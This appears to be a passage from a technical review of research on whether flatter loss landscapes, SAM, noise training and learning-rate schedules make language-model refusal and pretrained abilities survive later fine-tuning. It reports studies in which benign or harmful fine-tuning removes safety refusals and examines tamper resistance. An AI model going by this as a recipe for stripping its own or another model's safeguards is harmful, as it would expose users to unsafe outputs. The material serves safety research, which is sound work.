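Random noise mainly tests average curvature, but fine-tuning can damage a behaviour along a few sharp directions. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues estimated how sharp these directions are for refusal, before and after benign fine-tuning. Extra safety training made refusal look about a hundred times flatter, but training on 100 ordinary instructions still removed much of it. This is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that a behaviour lasts longer when the loss landscape around it is flat.

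The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refuse most harmful requests, and gave copies of both more safety training. The Align-256 copies trained on 256 safety examples, and the Align-10k copies on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. None gave an unsafe answer on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions.

### Flatter, but hardly more durable

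A Fisher matrix for a whole model would have billions of rows and columns, so Guo and colleagues estimated a separate one for each block, meaning a single weight matrix in a single layer. They took 100 harmful prompts from the Align-10k training data, each with its refusal. For each pair they computed gᵢ, the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal with respect to the block's weights. The estimate is

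F̂ = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + g₁₀₀g₁₀₀ᵀ) / 100

and its largest eigenvalue is their measure of the block's sharpness. As a control, they repeated the procedure with 100 questions and answers from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

In the original chat model, the sharpest direction accounted for 0.491 of the total curvature for refusal and 0.271 for the science questions, counting the 64 largest eigenvalues of each block. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 0.718 for refusal and 0.223 for the science questions. Such concentration is one of the conditions of Springer and colleagues' drift theorem.

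Align-10k training then lowered the largest eigenvalue about 100-fold in most layers. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but the last layers became sharper. The largest rise, 11.2-fold, was in the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the output of the layer's feed-forward part. For the science questions, the same matrix became only 1.2 times as sharp.

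The rates of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples show nothing like the hundredfold reduction in harm that the quadratic formula predicts when curvature drops a hundredfold and the displacement stays the same.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original chat model | Align-256 | Align-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
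| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Align-10k training helped Llama by 16 percentage points on Alpaca and by about 2 on Dolly, but made Qwen slightly worse on Alpaca. The Align-256 copies started with no unsafe answers but always ended up less safe than the original models did. A Llama model that learned to refuse through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67% unsafe answers after 100 Alpaca examples.

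Guo and colleagues stress that safety collapsed while knowledge declined only mildly. For example, a Llama model trained on SciQ dropped from 90.9% to 77.4% on SciQ questions. The contrast is weaker on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The Llama chat model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after five passes over the same 100 examples, while Qwen fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Part of Llama's lost refusal may therefore come from general damage to the model.

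### A route that fine-tuning overrides

The paper's explanation is that a model learns to recognise harmful content in pretraining, and safety training then adds a thin connection in the last layers from this recognition to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning disrupts the connection but leaves the recognition intact, so the model's tendency to comply overrides its refusal without erasing it.

To test this, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which words each layer would favour if the model stopped there. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score of any compliance word from the highest score of any refusal word. In the Align-10k model, this margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

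Guo and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into the same place in another. They took the Align-10k model's activation at the position where the answer begins and inserted it after the final layer of the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the original margin, and the reverse swap made the margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

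The 96.9% can't show that the damage came from a late layer. Only a normalisation and the output matrix come between the final layer's activation and the margin, so if fine-tuning had left these two unchanged, swapping that activation would have restored exactly 100%, whichever layer the damage came from. The paper also reports that the effect rises gradually with depth and becomes dominant at the end, which is more informative and gives some support to a late change.

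Experiments by Cao and colleagues support one half of the explanation and count against the other. After benign fine-tuning, the fixed classifiers still recognised harmful requests at the last token of the request. But at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. In models that had lost refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that token was typically 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in models that had kept them.

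Recognition therefore survives, as Guo and colleagues propose, but the change was "not a last-layer effect". Cao and colleagues could see it by the middle of the network in five of the eight models, so the computation that leads to refusal probably involves more than the final few layers.

### How quickly refusal returns

A few safety examples can restore refusal after benign fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 benign ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without further training, making Llama begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for Align-256 and from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k.

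The apology does not indicate which requests are harmful, so the researchers infer that the model still had this information. But an apology would also make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers tested the retrained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which would not reveal such refusals.

*Safety at One Shot* offers a better check. After Llama-2-7B-chat had learned to write database queries, it was trained on a single refusal of a request to bypass security checks. Unsafe answers fell from 15.4% to 0%. The model scored the same as before on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers to ordinary questions, so it had not started refusing everything.

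The method also worked after reversal training. After training on 100 harmful examples, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave unsafe answers to 95.5% of requests. Training it on the single refusal reduced that rate to zero. The unsafe-answer rates of Mistral and Qwen models fell to slightly below their original levels of 23.6% and 12.1%.

If fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove refusal and another handful can restore it, small weight changes in some directions must affect refusal a great deal. This fits the view that refusal depends on a few sharp directions much better than the view that it sits in a basin that is wide in every direction.

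### Low-rank adapters and adaptive SAM

Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) as gentler ways of fine-tuning. ASAM is a version of SAM that scales the neighbourhood to the size of each weight. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers after training on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | Full fine-tuning, 100 / 5,000 | LoRA, 100 / 5,000 | ASAM, 100 / 5,000 |
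|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 75.4% / 71.2% | 2.4% / 44.8% | 63.3% / 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Align-10k | 59.6% / 67.6% | 11.0% / 31.2% | 42.1% / 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.6% / 57.9% | 4.5% / 9.1% | 32.7% / 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Align-10k | 67.5% / 57.6% | 2.5% / 16.7% | 24.5% / 34.2% |

LoRA protected refusal well at first but less well with more data. ASAM helped less, and for the original Qwen model its advantage had disappeared by 5,000 examples. The paper attributes this to both methods keeping the sharpness of the last layers low only until the accumulated movement of the weights becomes too large.

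The paper doesn't report curvature for any of the LoRA or ASAM models, so this explanation is untested. ASAM was used to flatten the loss on Alpaca answers, which need not flatten the loss for refusal. The LoRA result may be explained just by the weights moving less. LoRA training on 100 examples took about 20 updates and hardly changed the Llama chat model's MMLU score (68.2%, compared with 55.0% after full fine-tuning). Training on 5,000 examples took nearly 800 updates.

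### How confidence imitates flatness

The hundredfold drop in curvature may say more about the model's confidence than about the width of its basin. Suppose again that a model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−sw)), where w is a weight and s is the strength of the weight's influence. The gradient of the log-probability is s(1 − p) for refusing and −sp for complying. The Fisher matrix averages the squares of these gradients, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

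F = p · s²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · s²p² = s²p(1 − p)

F therefore shrinks as the model becomes more certain, even if s stays the same.

Guo and colleagues used a different quantity in their measurements. They took the gradient only for the refusal in the data, not for answers sampled from the model. This is the "empirical Fisher", and in the example it equals s²(1 − p)², which shrinks faster still. With s = 1:

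| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.000999 | 90 times smaller |
| Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 times smaller |
| Distance w must move before p falls to 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 times longer |

Greater confidence makes refusal more durable here, but by much less than the curvature implies. The quadratic formula predicts a basin 9.5 times as wide using the Fisher value and 100 times as wide using the empirical one. Both predictions are too high because the formula assumes constant curvature, whereas p(1 − p) rises to its peak of 0.25 in both models as w falls.

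Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 is enough to cut the empirical Fisher a hundredfold, but it only roughly doubles the distance to even odds, measured in log-odds. The Align-10k model's confidence is unsurprising, because the 100 test refusals came from its own training data and it had also learned GPT-4o's phrasing. The original Llama model might refuse the same requests but give GPT-4o's exact wording a low probability, which would make its refusals look sharp.

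Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warned about this problem in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. When a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly, each example's gradient is close to zero and so is the empirical Fisher, though the Hessian generally isn't. They also showed that the empirical Fisher contains the average gradient multiplied by its own transpose. A model that hasn't yet learned a set of refusals has a non-zero average gradient on them, so the empirical Fisher's leading direction can partly reflect the slope of the loss. Refusals also tend to resemble one another, so their gradients point the same way. Both effects could inflate the 0.491 share, which Guo and colleagues measured in the original chat model.

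This effect can be misleading, because a network's loss can become flatter while its output becomes more sensitive to its weights. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes this in an image classifier trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. Late in training, the largest eigenvalue of the network's Hessian fell. When the researchers left out the factor p(1 − p), so that the matrix measured only how strongly the weights affect the output score, its largest eigenvalue kept rising.

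For convolutional image classifiers, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives a formula for the trace of the Hessian that contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the predicted probability of each class. With ten classes, this sum is about 0.9 when the probabilities are nearly equal and approaches zero as one class receives almost all the probability. *Flatness is a False Friend* reports curvature rising instead in a simple digit classifier, where a penalty that kept the weights small raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8, while accuracy on held-out digits improved slightly.

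The empirical Fisher can still be useful for ranking weights within one network. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) tested several versions of the matrix in elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. On a sequence of image tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% with no protection. But the absolute size of the matrix was much less reliable. On an easier sequence, one common shortcut needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact version. The hundredfold drop is a difference in absolute size between two models, so it depends on this less reliable property.

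Elastic weight consolidation can also fail to protect the weights behind confident, correct answers. Liu and Chang (2026) show in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that the method assigns these weights almost no importance, so later training can overwrite them. Reversing the sign of the network's output scores when computing importance keeps the gradients large, and this reduced forgetting in their tests.

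A better measurement of refusal would use harmful prompts that the model had not trained on, and refusals sampled from the model itself. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. Reporting how sensitive the output scores are to the weights, without the probability factor, would separate the model's confidence from the influence of the weights.

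### Does the sharpening cause the collapse?

The 11.2-fold rise in the final layer could also come from the model being less sure of its refusals after fine-tuning, which raises 1 − p and with it the empirical Fisher. The science questions would show a smaller rise because the model still answered most of them correctly. In that case, the sharpening would be a result of the lost refusals.

A loss of confidence can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. The same errors in the output probabilities feed into the gradients of every layer, so lower confidence should tend to raise the curvature throughout the network. But the curvature fell in the middle layers and rose only near the end. Fine-tuning probably also changed how strongly different layers influence the refusal.

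Even if the last layers did become more sensitive, high curvature alone doesn't stop a model from refusing. The original Llama model had much higher refusal curvature than the Align-10k model across most of the network, yet it gave unsafe answers to only 6.2% of requests. After fine-tuning, the Align-10k model still had lower curvature than the original in most middle layers, but it gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of requests.

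The timing of the change in curvature is also unknown, because Guo and colleagues measured curvature only before and after fine-tuning. Sharpness that appears at the end of a run can't have caused damage at the beginning. Cao and colleagues took measurements during fine-tuning for their classifiers. After 25 of 200 steps, the separation just before the answer had already dropped to 50% of its original size, close to its final 45%, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Measuring curvature at similar intervals would show whether it rises before refusals disappear.

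Guo and colleagues present evidence against one rival explanation, that a few benign examples push the weights in a harmful direction. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. The original chat model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second way of choosing examples helped the original model less, and it left the Align-10k model less safe than random examples did. Overlap with harmful gradients therefore affects how much refusal a model loses, but avoiding the examples with the most overlap doesn't prevent the loss. Even the least similar Alpaca examples may have some overlap.

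Researchers could test the proposed route directly by freezing the last layers' feed-forward weights during benign fine-tuning and checking whether refusal survives. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two discouraging studies of a similar approach, in which researchers identified and froze safety-critical weights but fine-tuning still weakened safety.

### Can safety be separated from other abilities?

A behaviour can depend on a few directions that other behaviours also depend on. Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the curvature was for refusals and for science questions, but they did not check whether the sharpest directions were the same for both.

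Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of safety training amplify both harmful and mathematical learning, but the relative size of the two effects differed between models. In Llama-2-7B, the part of a harmful weight change that lay in the leading quarter of these directions produced about 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a randomly chosen quarter. For training on mathematics, the figures were about 40% and 30% of the full gain. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading directions had a larger advantage for mathematics (35% against 13%) than for harmfulness (39% against 24%). In some models, harmful training seems to depend on these directions more than mathematical training does.

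Their other main test compared the weight changes directly. For each kind of training, they found the set of directions that contained most of the weight change, then measured how much each pair of sets overlapped, from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own directions, safety training and harmful training should overlap more with each other than either does with mathematical training. Instead, mathematical and harmful training overlapped most.

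These two runs began from the same aligned model, which could account for some of the overlap. But when the researchers trained base models only on safe answers and then fine-tuned them, the largest overlap was between the safety training and the fine-tuning on mathematics, which had different starting points. The pattern held in individual layers and in a model whose safety training used direct preference optimisation.

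Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap in the activations produced by mathematical and harmful prompts, and they conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models. That conclusion is too strong for activations, because the linear classifiers of Cao and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. An overlap score compares the directions along which activations vary most, whereas a classifier can use any direction, including one with little variation. For example, a line can separate two long, parallel clouds of points even though both vary most in the same direction.

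## Experiments that change pretraining

Measurements on released models can't isolate the effect of flatness, because those models also differ in size, data and confidence. Researchers can isolate it better by pretraining small models, changing one setting at a time, and comparing what each model forgets during fine-tuning. Interest in these experiments grew from the unexpected finding that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning.

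### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining eventually made OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, perform worse after fine-tuning. (Springer, Lee and colleagues, who proved the drift theorem, are a different group.) The model's developers had released versions saved at many points during pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned these to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was the best before fine-tuning. Afterward, it scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also did about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and question answering, and fell to roughly the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

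The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. In their paper's title, "harder to fine-tune" mainly means that overtrained models lose old abilities more easily, not that they resist change. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on the new task kept improving with more pretraining, but it also lost more performance on older tasks.

They saw no such decline in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model might also decline with longer pretraining.

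The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later versions had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering gave the same pattern.

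Greater sensitivity doesn't always make the final model worse, because the starting model also improves with pretraining. This improvement outweighs the extra damage only up to a point. Larger noise or a higher learning rate makes that point come earlier. A lower learning rate can delay it, but the model may then learn less of the new task. After fine-tuning on four of six datasets, models with more pretraining eventually got worse at predicting web text, even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each new task.

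They explain the pattern with a small network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, and has to reproduce a target matrix. The target consists of features of different strengths σ (its singular values), and training learns the strongest ones first. Let the matrices have d rows and columns, and let the noise added to each weight have standard deviation γ. Learning a feature lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something more to damage, which costs 2dγ²σ. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by

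(2dγ² − σ)σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term in the bracket is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Only weak features remain late in pretraining, so further learning lowers the intact network's loss but raises the noisy network's. Each new feature also adds to the trace of the Hessian, so the network becomes sharper even with no change in the learning rate.

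### Flatter pretraining, less forgetting

Watts and colleagues tried to prevent this loss of durability by keeping the pretraining loss landscape flat. They did more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs, using models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights and 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They trained some models with SAM, which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point, and others with AdamW alone. They also varied the peak learning rate and the length of annealing, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. They expected higher learning rates to keep the landscape flatter because gradient descent tends to hold the largest curvature near 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

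The researchers fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared runs that had reached the same fine-tuning loss. The main comparison used models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 for the model pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage was also large for texts about music. It was smallest for Tülu-3, a collection of instructions and answers, probably because that collection is more similar to the pretraining text.

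Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss and found that those trained with SAM forgot less than those trained with AdamW. This suggests that SAM does not help simply by slowing pretraining down, which would have much the same effect as stopping early. On code, music and one of the two mathematics datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43. The SAM models did not reach such a point within the budgets tested.

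Simpler changes also reduced forgetting. Raising the peak learning rate helped, even beyond the rate that produced the best base model. Annealing for 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing for 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting. A developer who chooses these settings by pretraining loss alone would therefore get a model that forgets more when fine-tuned.

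In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) left out annealing altogether in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The table compares these models' results with the best result from any schedule that lowered the learning rate.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
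| 1 billion weights | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 1.5 points lower | 0.7 points higher |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

In the smaller model, lowering the learning rate made the trace of the Hessian two to three times as large. The gains after fine-tuning are modest. The scores combine instruction following, which the models had just learned, with general knowledge from pretraining, so they show that the final model was better but not how much it had forgotten.

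### A test on a larger model

Watts and colleagues found that using SAM for only the last 10% of pretraining kept much of the benefit with far less compute, which made a larger test practical. They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with AdamW and one with SAM. The copies then performed almost equally, averaging 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks.

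The researchers then fine-tuned both copies and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. The SAM copy lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after training on MetaMath and 22% less after StackMathQA, both mathematics collections, and 35% less after Tülu-3.

The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. Its results section describes the SAM copy as more robust "across all four datasets", and the caption to its main figure makes the same claim. But the text gives no percentage for MusicPile, and the conclusion states that SAM did not reduce forgetting there, so the evidence at this scale is best treated as covering three datasets. Music was among the kinds of data where SAM helped the small models most, so small-model results may not predict which kinds will benefit in larger models.

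The SAM copy also lost 40% less performance when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits, but this figure depends heavily on one benchmark. Rounding cut the AdamW copy's score on GSM8K from 44.0 to 21.6, and the SAM copy's from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average loss relative to the AdamW copy's scores before rounding was 2.3 points for the AdamW copy and 1.9 for the SAM copy, about 17% less. A similar breakdown for the fine-tuned models would show whether those results also depend on one benchmark.

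### Is lower curvature the reason?

After fine-tuning their 60-million-weight models on code, Watts and colleagues used the Hessian to measure κ, the curvature of the pretraining loss along the displacement that fine-tuning produced. κ increased with the amount of pretraining, but it was lower throughout and increased more slowly in the SAM models. Higher peak learning rates also reduced it.

This fits the theory, since the quadratic formula predicts less forgetting when κ is lower. But the formula usually overestimates forgetting in these models, and did so more for AdamW models than for SAM models, so the predicted gap between the two methods can be larger than the real one.

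The researchers conclude that SAM reduced forgetting by flattening the loss rather than by shortening the displacement Δ. Their curvature measurements alone can't establish this, because κ doesn't include the length of Δ. They also compared κ at a single fine-tuning learning rate, but compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. Reporting both κ and ‖Δ‖ for runs with equal fine-tuning loss would show how much each contributed.

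The curvature of the fine-tuning loss could matter as well. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had forgotten more. A parabola with curvature a shows why this could happen. For each unit of distance moved, a gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by only

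1 − ηa/2

times as much as a tiny step would. This fraction is 95% when ηa = 0.1 and 50% when ηa = 1. Long steps therefore move the weights farther for the same amount of learning, and a sharper fine-tuning loss has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues found something similar in OLMo-1B. As they lengthened a training step, the model's representations changed in proportion to the step's length, but the fine-tuning loss fell by less and less. Later pretraining checkpoints, which were sharper, behaved as though they were being trained at a higher learning rate. A flat model might therefore forget less partly because it learns the new task more efficiently.

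Current experiments can't separate this effect from the flatness of the old loss. Yano and colleagues measured curvature on pretraining text and fine-tuning data, and found that lowering the learning rate sharpened both losses by a similar factor. SAM may also flatten both.

### Pretraining with random noise

Chen and colleagues flattened a model more directly. At each step of pretraining, they added fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, computed the gradient there and applied it to the original weights. This minimises the average loss over many noisy copies, which for small noise is about

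L(w) + ½σ²Tr(H)

The second term penalises the trace, and therefore the average curvature. Each step needs one gradient computation, compared with two for SAM.

A version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights, trained with noise of σ = 0.01, had a loss of 2.97 on web text after 300,000 steps, compared with 2.94 for a model trained with AdamW. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the noise-trained model's loss on web text to 3.37 and the AdamW model's to 3.49. The noise-trained model therefore forgot about a quarter less, with a rise in loss of 0.40 instead of 0.55, and it learned Alpaca at nearly the same rate.

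In a shorter experiment, Chen and colleagues compared noise training with SAM at two values of ρ, the size of the neighbourhood that SAM considers. The table gives the loss on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics had moved the weights by various distances.

| Pretraining method | Before fine-tuning | Distance 1.1 | Distance 2.3 | Distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 4.27 | 5.99 | 7.64 |
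| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.07 | 3.65 | 6.85 | 8.10 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 5.88 |
| Random noise | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.56 | 4.57 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that noise training prevents forgetting better than SAM. This holds for long displacements, but SAM with ρ = 1 did slightly better at the shortest one in the table. Results for code and another collection of web text followed the same pattern. The short displacements are probably more relevant in practice, because a model with a loss of 6 or 7 has lost most of its ability to predict text. The comparison also matches the distance moved rather than the amount learned, so it is less informative about forgetting than the one by Watts and colleagues.

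Chen and colleagues also argue that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, but their own figures show the opposite at equal distances. Random noise that moved the AdamW model's weights by about 113 raised its loss by 0.08. Mathematics training moved the weights by only 1.1, about a hundredth as far, but raised the loss by 1.22, about 15 times as much. If the quadratic formula held over both distances, the curvature along the fine-tuning direction would be about 150,000 times the average.

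Tolerance to noise also did not always predict durability. Chen and colleagues trained another model with a mild form of dropout that adds noise to the activations. Under the heaviest weight noise, its loss reached 4.97, compared with 7.41 for the AdamW model. But after the largest displacement from mathematics training, its loss was 11.79, compared with 7.64 for AdamW. Evidently, training can flatten the loss landscape in the average direction without flattening it in the directions that fine-tuning takes.

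### Does longer pretraining widen the basin?

Chen and colleagues also observed that basins grow wider during pretraining, and they suggest that overtraining might therefore make a model more robust to later fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found instead that sensitivity grew as pretraining continued, and Watts and colleagues found the same. Differences in what the researchers measured, in model size or in the learning-rate schedule could explain the conflict.

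The basin in a benchmark score can widen while the basin in the loss narrows. Suppose noise of size z in the weights typically changes a model's log-odds between two possible answers by sz, and the correct answer leads by m in log-odds. The answer then typically flips when z reaches m/s. If longer pretraining doubles s from 1 to 2 but raises m from 1 to 3 on a benchmark question, this threshold rises from 1 to 1.5, so the basin in the benchmark score is wider.

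Ordinary text contains many words that nobody could predict with confidence, and a good model stays uncertain about them. If the model gives one of two possible words a probability p of 62% throughout pretraining, and the word occurs that often, small noise that shifts the word's log-odds by sz raises the average loss by about ½p(1 − p)s²z². Doubling s therefore quadruples the increase. As a result, the same model can have a wider basin in its benchmark scores and a sharper loss on web text.

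This could explain part of the conflict, because Chen and colleagues usually define basins by scores, while the other two groups mostly measured how well models predict web text. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the decline in OLMo-1B showed up in benchmark scores, and Chen and colleagues plotted the loss for the GPT-2 models they pretrained themselves.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Rofin and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise rose during pretraining in several models, including Apertus, which has 8 billion weights. Larger models tolerate more noise, and the 7-billion-weight model of Springer, Goyal and colleagues showed no decline, but comparing a small model with a large one is different from following one model through training. The kind of network may matter more. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which examined whether small disturbances during fine-tuning send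 a network to a different basin, found that longer pretraining made small image models more stable but could make language models less stable.

The learning-rate schedule has the most evidence behind it. Apertus and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, were pretrained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell at the end. Rofin and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. They therefore attribute overtraining more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The results are compatible with a basin that widened while the learning rate was high, but they don't show any widening.

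The controlled runs by Springer, Goyal and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because models with more pretraining were more sensitive even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. The length of the low-rate phase may still have contributed. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, which stays below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of a run, or 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. Watts and colleagues found that longer annealing increased forgetting even when the total number of tokens stayed the same.

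Watts and colleagues' comparison of token budgets has a related problem. They tuned the peak learning rate for each budget, and for the 60-million-weight model the rate fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. Lower peak rates also increase curvature, so some of the apparent effect of longer pretraining may have come from the lower rate. This problem doesn't affect SAM's advantage, because the SAM and AdamW models used the same rates.

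Sensitivity probably depends on both the learning rate schedule and the amount of pretraining. The matrix example shows that learning more can increase sensitivity even when the learning rate stays the same, while SmolLM3 and Apertus suggest that this effect can be small over long stretches of real pretraining. To separate the two factors, researchers could train one model for a long time at a constant learning rate, save checkpoints, and test each checkpoint both as it is and after a short annealing period of fixed length. Measuring both loss and benchmark scores on the same checkpoints would also show how much the results depend on the measure.

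### Less collateral loss is not resistance to reversal

Watts and colleagues compared models that had learned a new task equally well. This is the right comparison for benign fine-tuning, where a customer wants the model to learn the task and a more durable model loses less of what it had already learned. In reversal training, the new task is to lose the old behaviour, so two models that have learned equally well to comply with harmful requests have, by the same measure, lost refusal equally. For reversal, it is more useful to compare how much data, computation or damage to other abilities is required, which the experiments on flatter pretraining did not measure.

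Those experiments also measured general abilities from pretraining, not refusal. Developers usually train refusal later, and it could still depend on a few sharp directions. Flat pretraining could even help an attacker if it lets the model learn new tasks more efficiently, as the work of Rofin and colleagues suggests. Chen and colleagues present it as an advantage that noise training did not reduce the model's ability to learn Alpaca, but a model that learns ordinary instructions easily may learn harmful ones just as easily.

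Other pretraining experiments from 2026 did test whether fine-tuning reverses learned behaviour, using methods that aren't designed to flatten the loss. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) taught models during pretraining to write reflections on safety, then fine-tuned them on benign and on harmful data. The share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed near zero after benign training and low after harmful training, but rose above 75% for an ordinary baseline and for another safety-trained model. However, the reflection was triggered by a marker that the researchers added to each prompt. Someone who controls the weights could leave the marker out, so the test is more relevant to companies that fine-tune models for customers but keep control of the prompts.

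*DETER* (2026) concerns dangerous knowledge rather than refusal. It interrupts pretraining with periodic updates that suppress a chosen subject, to make that subject harder to learn later. The test measures how much fine-tuning on the subject a model needs to match one pretrained on unfiltered data. The researchers tune the attacker's learning rate because earlier work showed that stronger fine-tuning settings can remove much of a defence's apparent durability. A study of flat pretraining would need the same precaution, since a flatter loss may allow a higher learning rate.

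In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason not to judge a model's resistance from its contents alone. They construct a model that contains no information about a removed capability, by two different measures, yet recovers it in a single gradient step. The speed of recovery also depends on how the weights represent the model's function, which can change without affecting any output. Geometry therefore matters for reversal, but the relevant geometry is that of the loss the attacker minimises, which sharpness-aware pretraining does not control.

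Nobody appears to have directly tested whether flatter pretraining makes refusal harder to reverse, although the OLMo-2-1B models would suit the test well. Researchers could give the SAM and AdamW copies the same refusal training, check that both refuse equally often and with equal confidence, and then train both on harmful answers at a wide range of learning rates. The answer would be yes if the SAM copy still needed more steps or more examples at the attacker's best learning rate.

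## Experiments on making a fine-tuned change last

Pretraining a model into a flatter region of the loss landscape helps it keep the abilities it had before fine-tuning. Developers also want changes made by fine-tuning, such as refusal or unlearning, to last through later training that opposes them.

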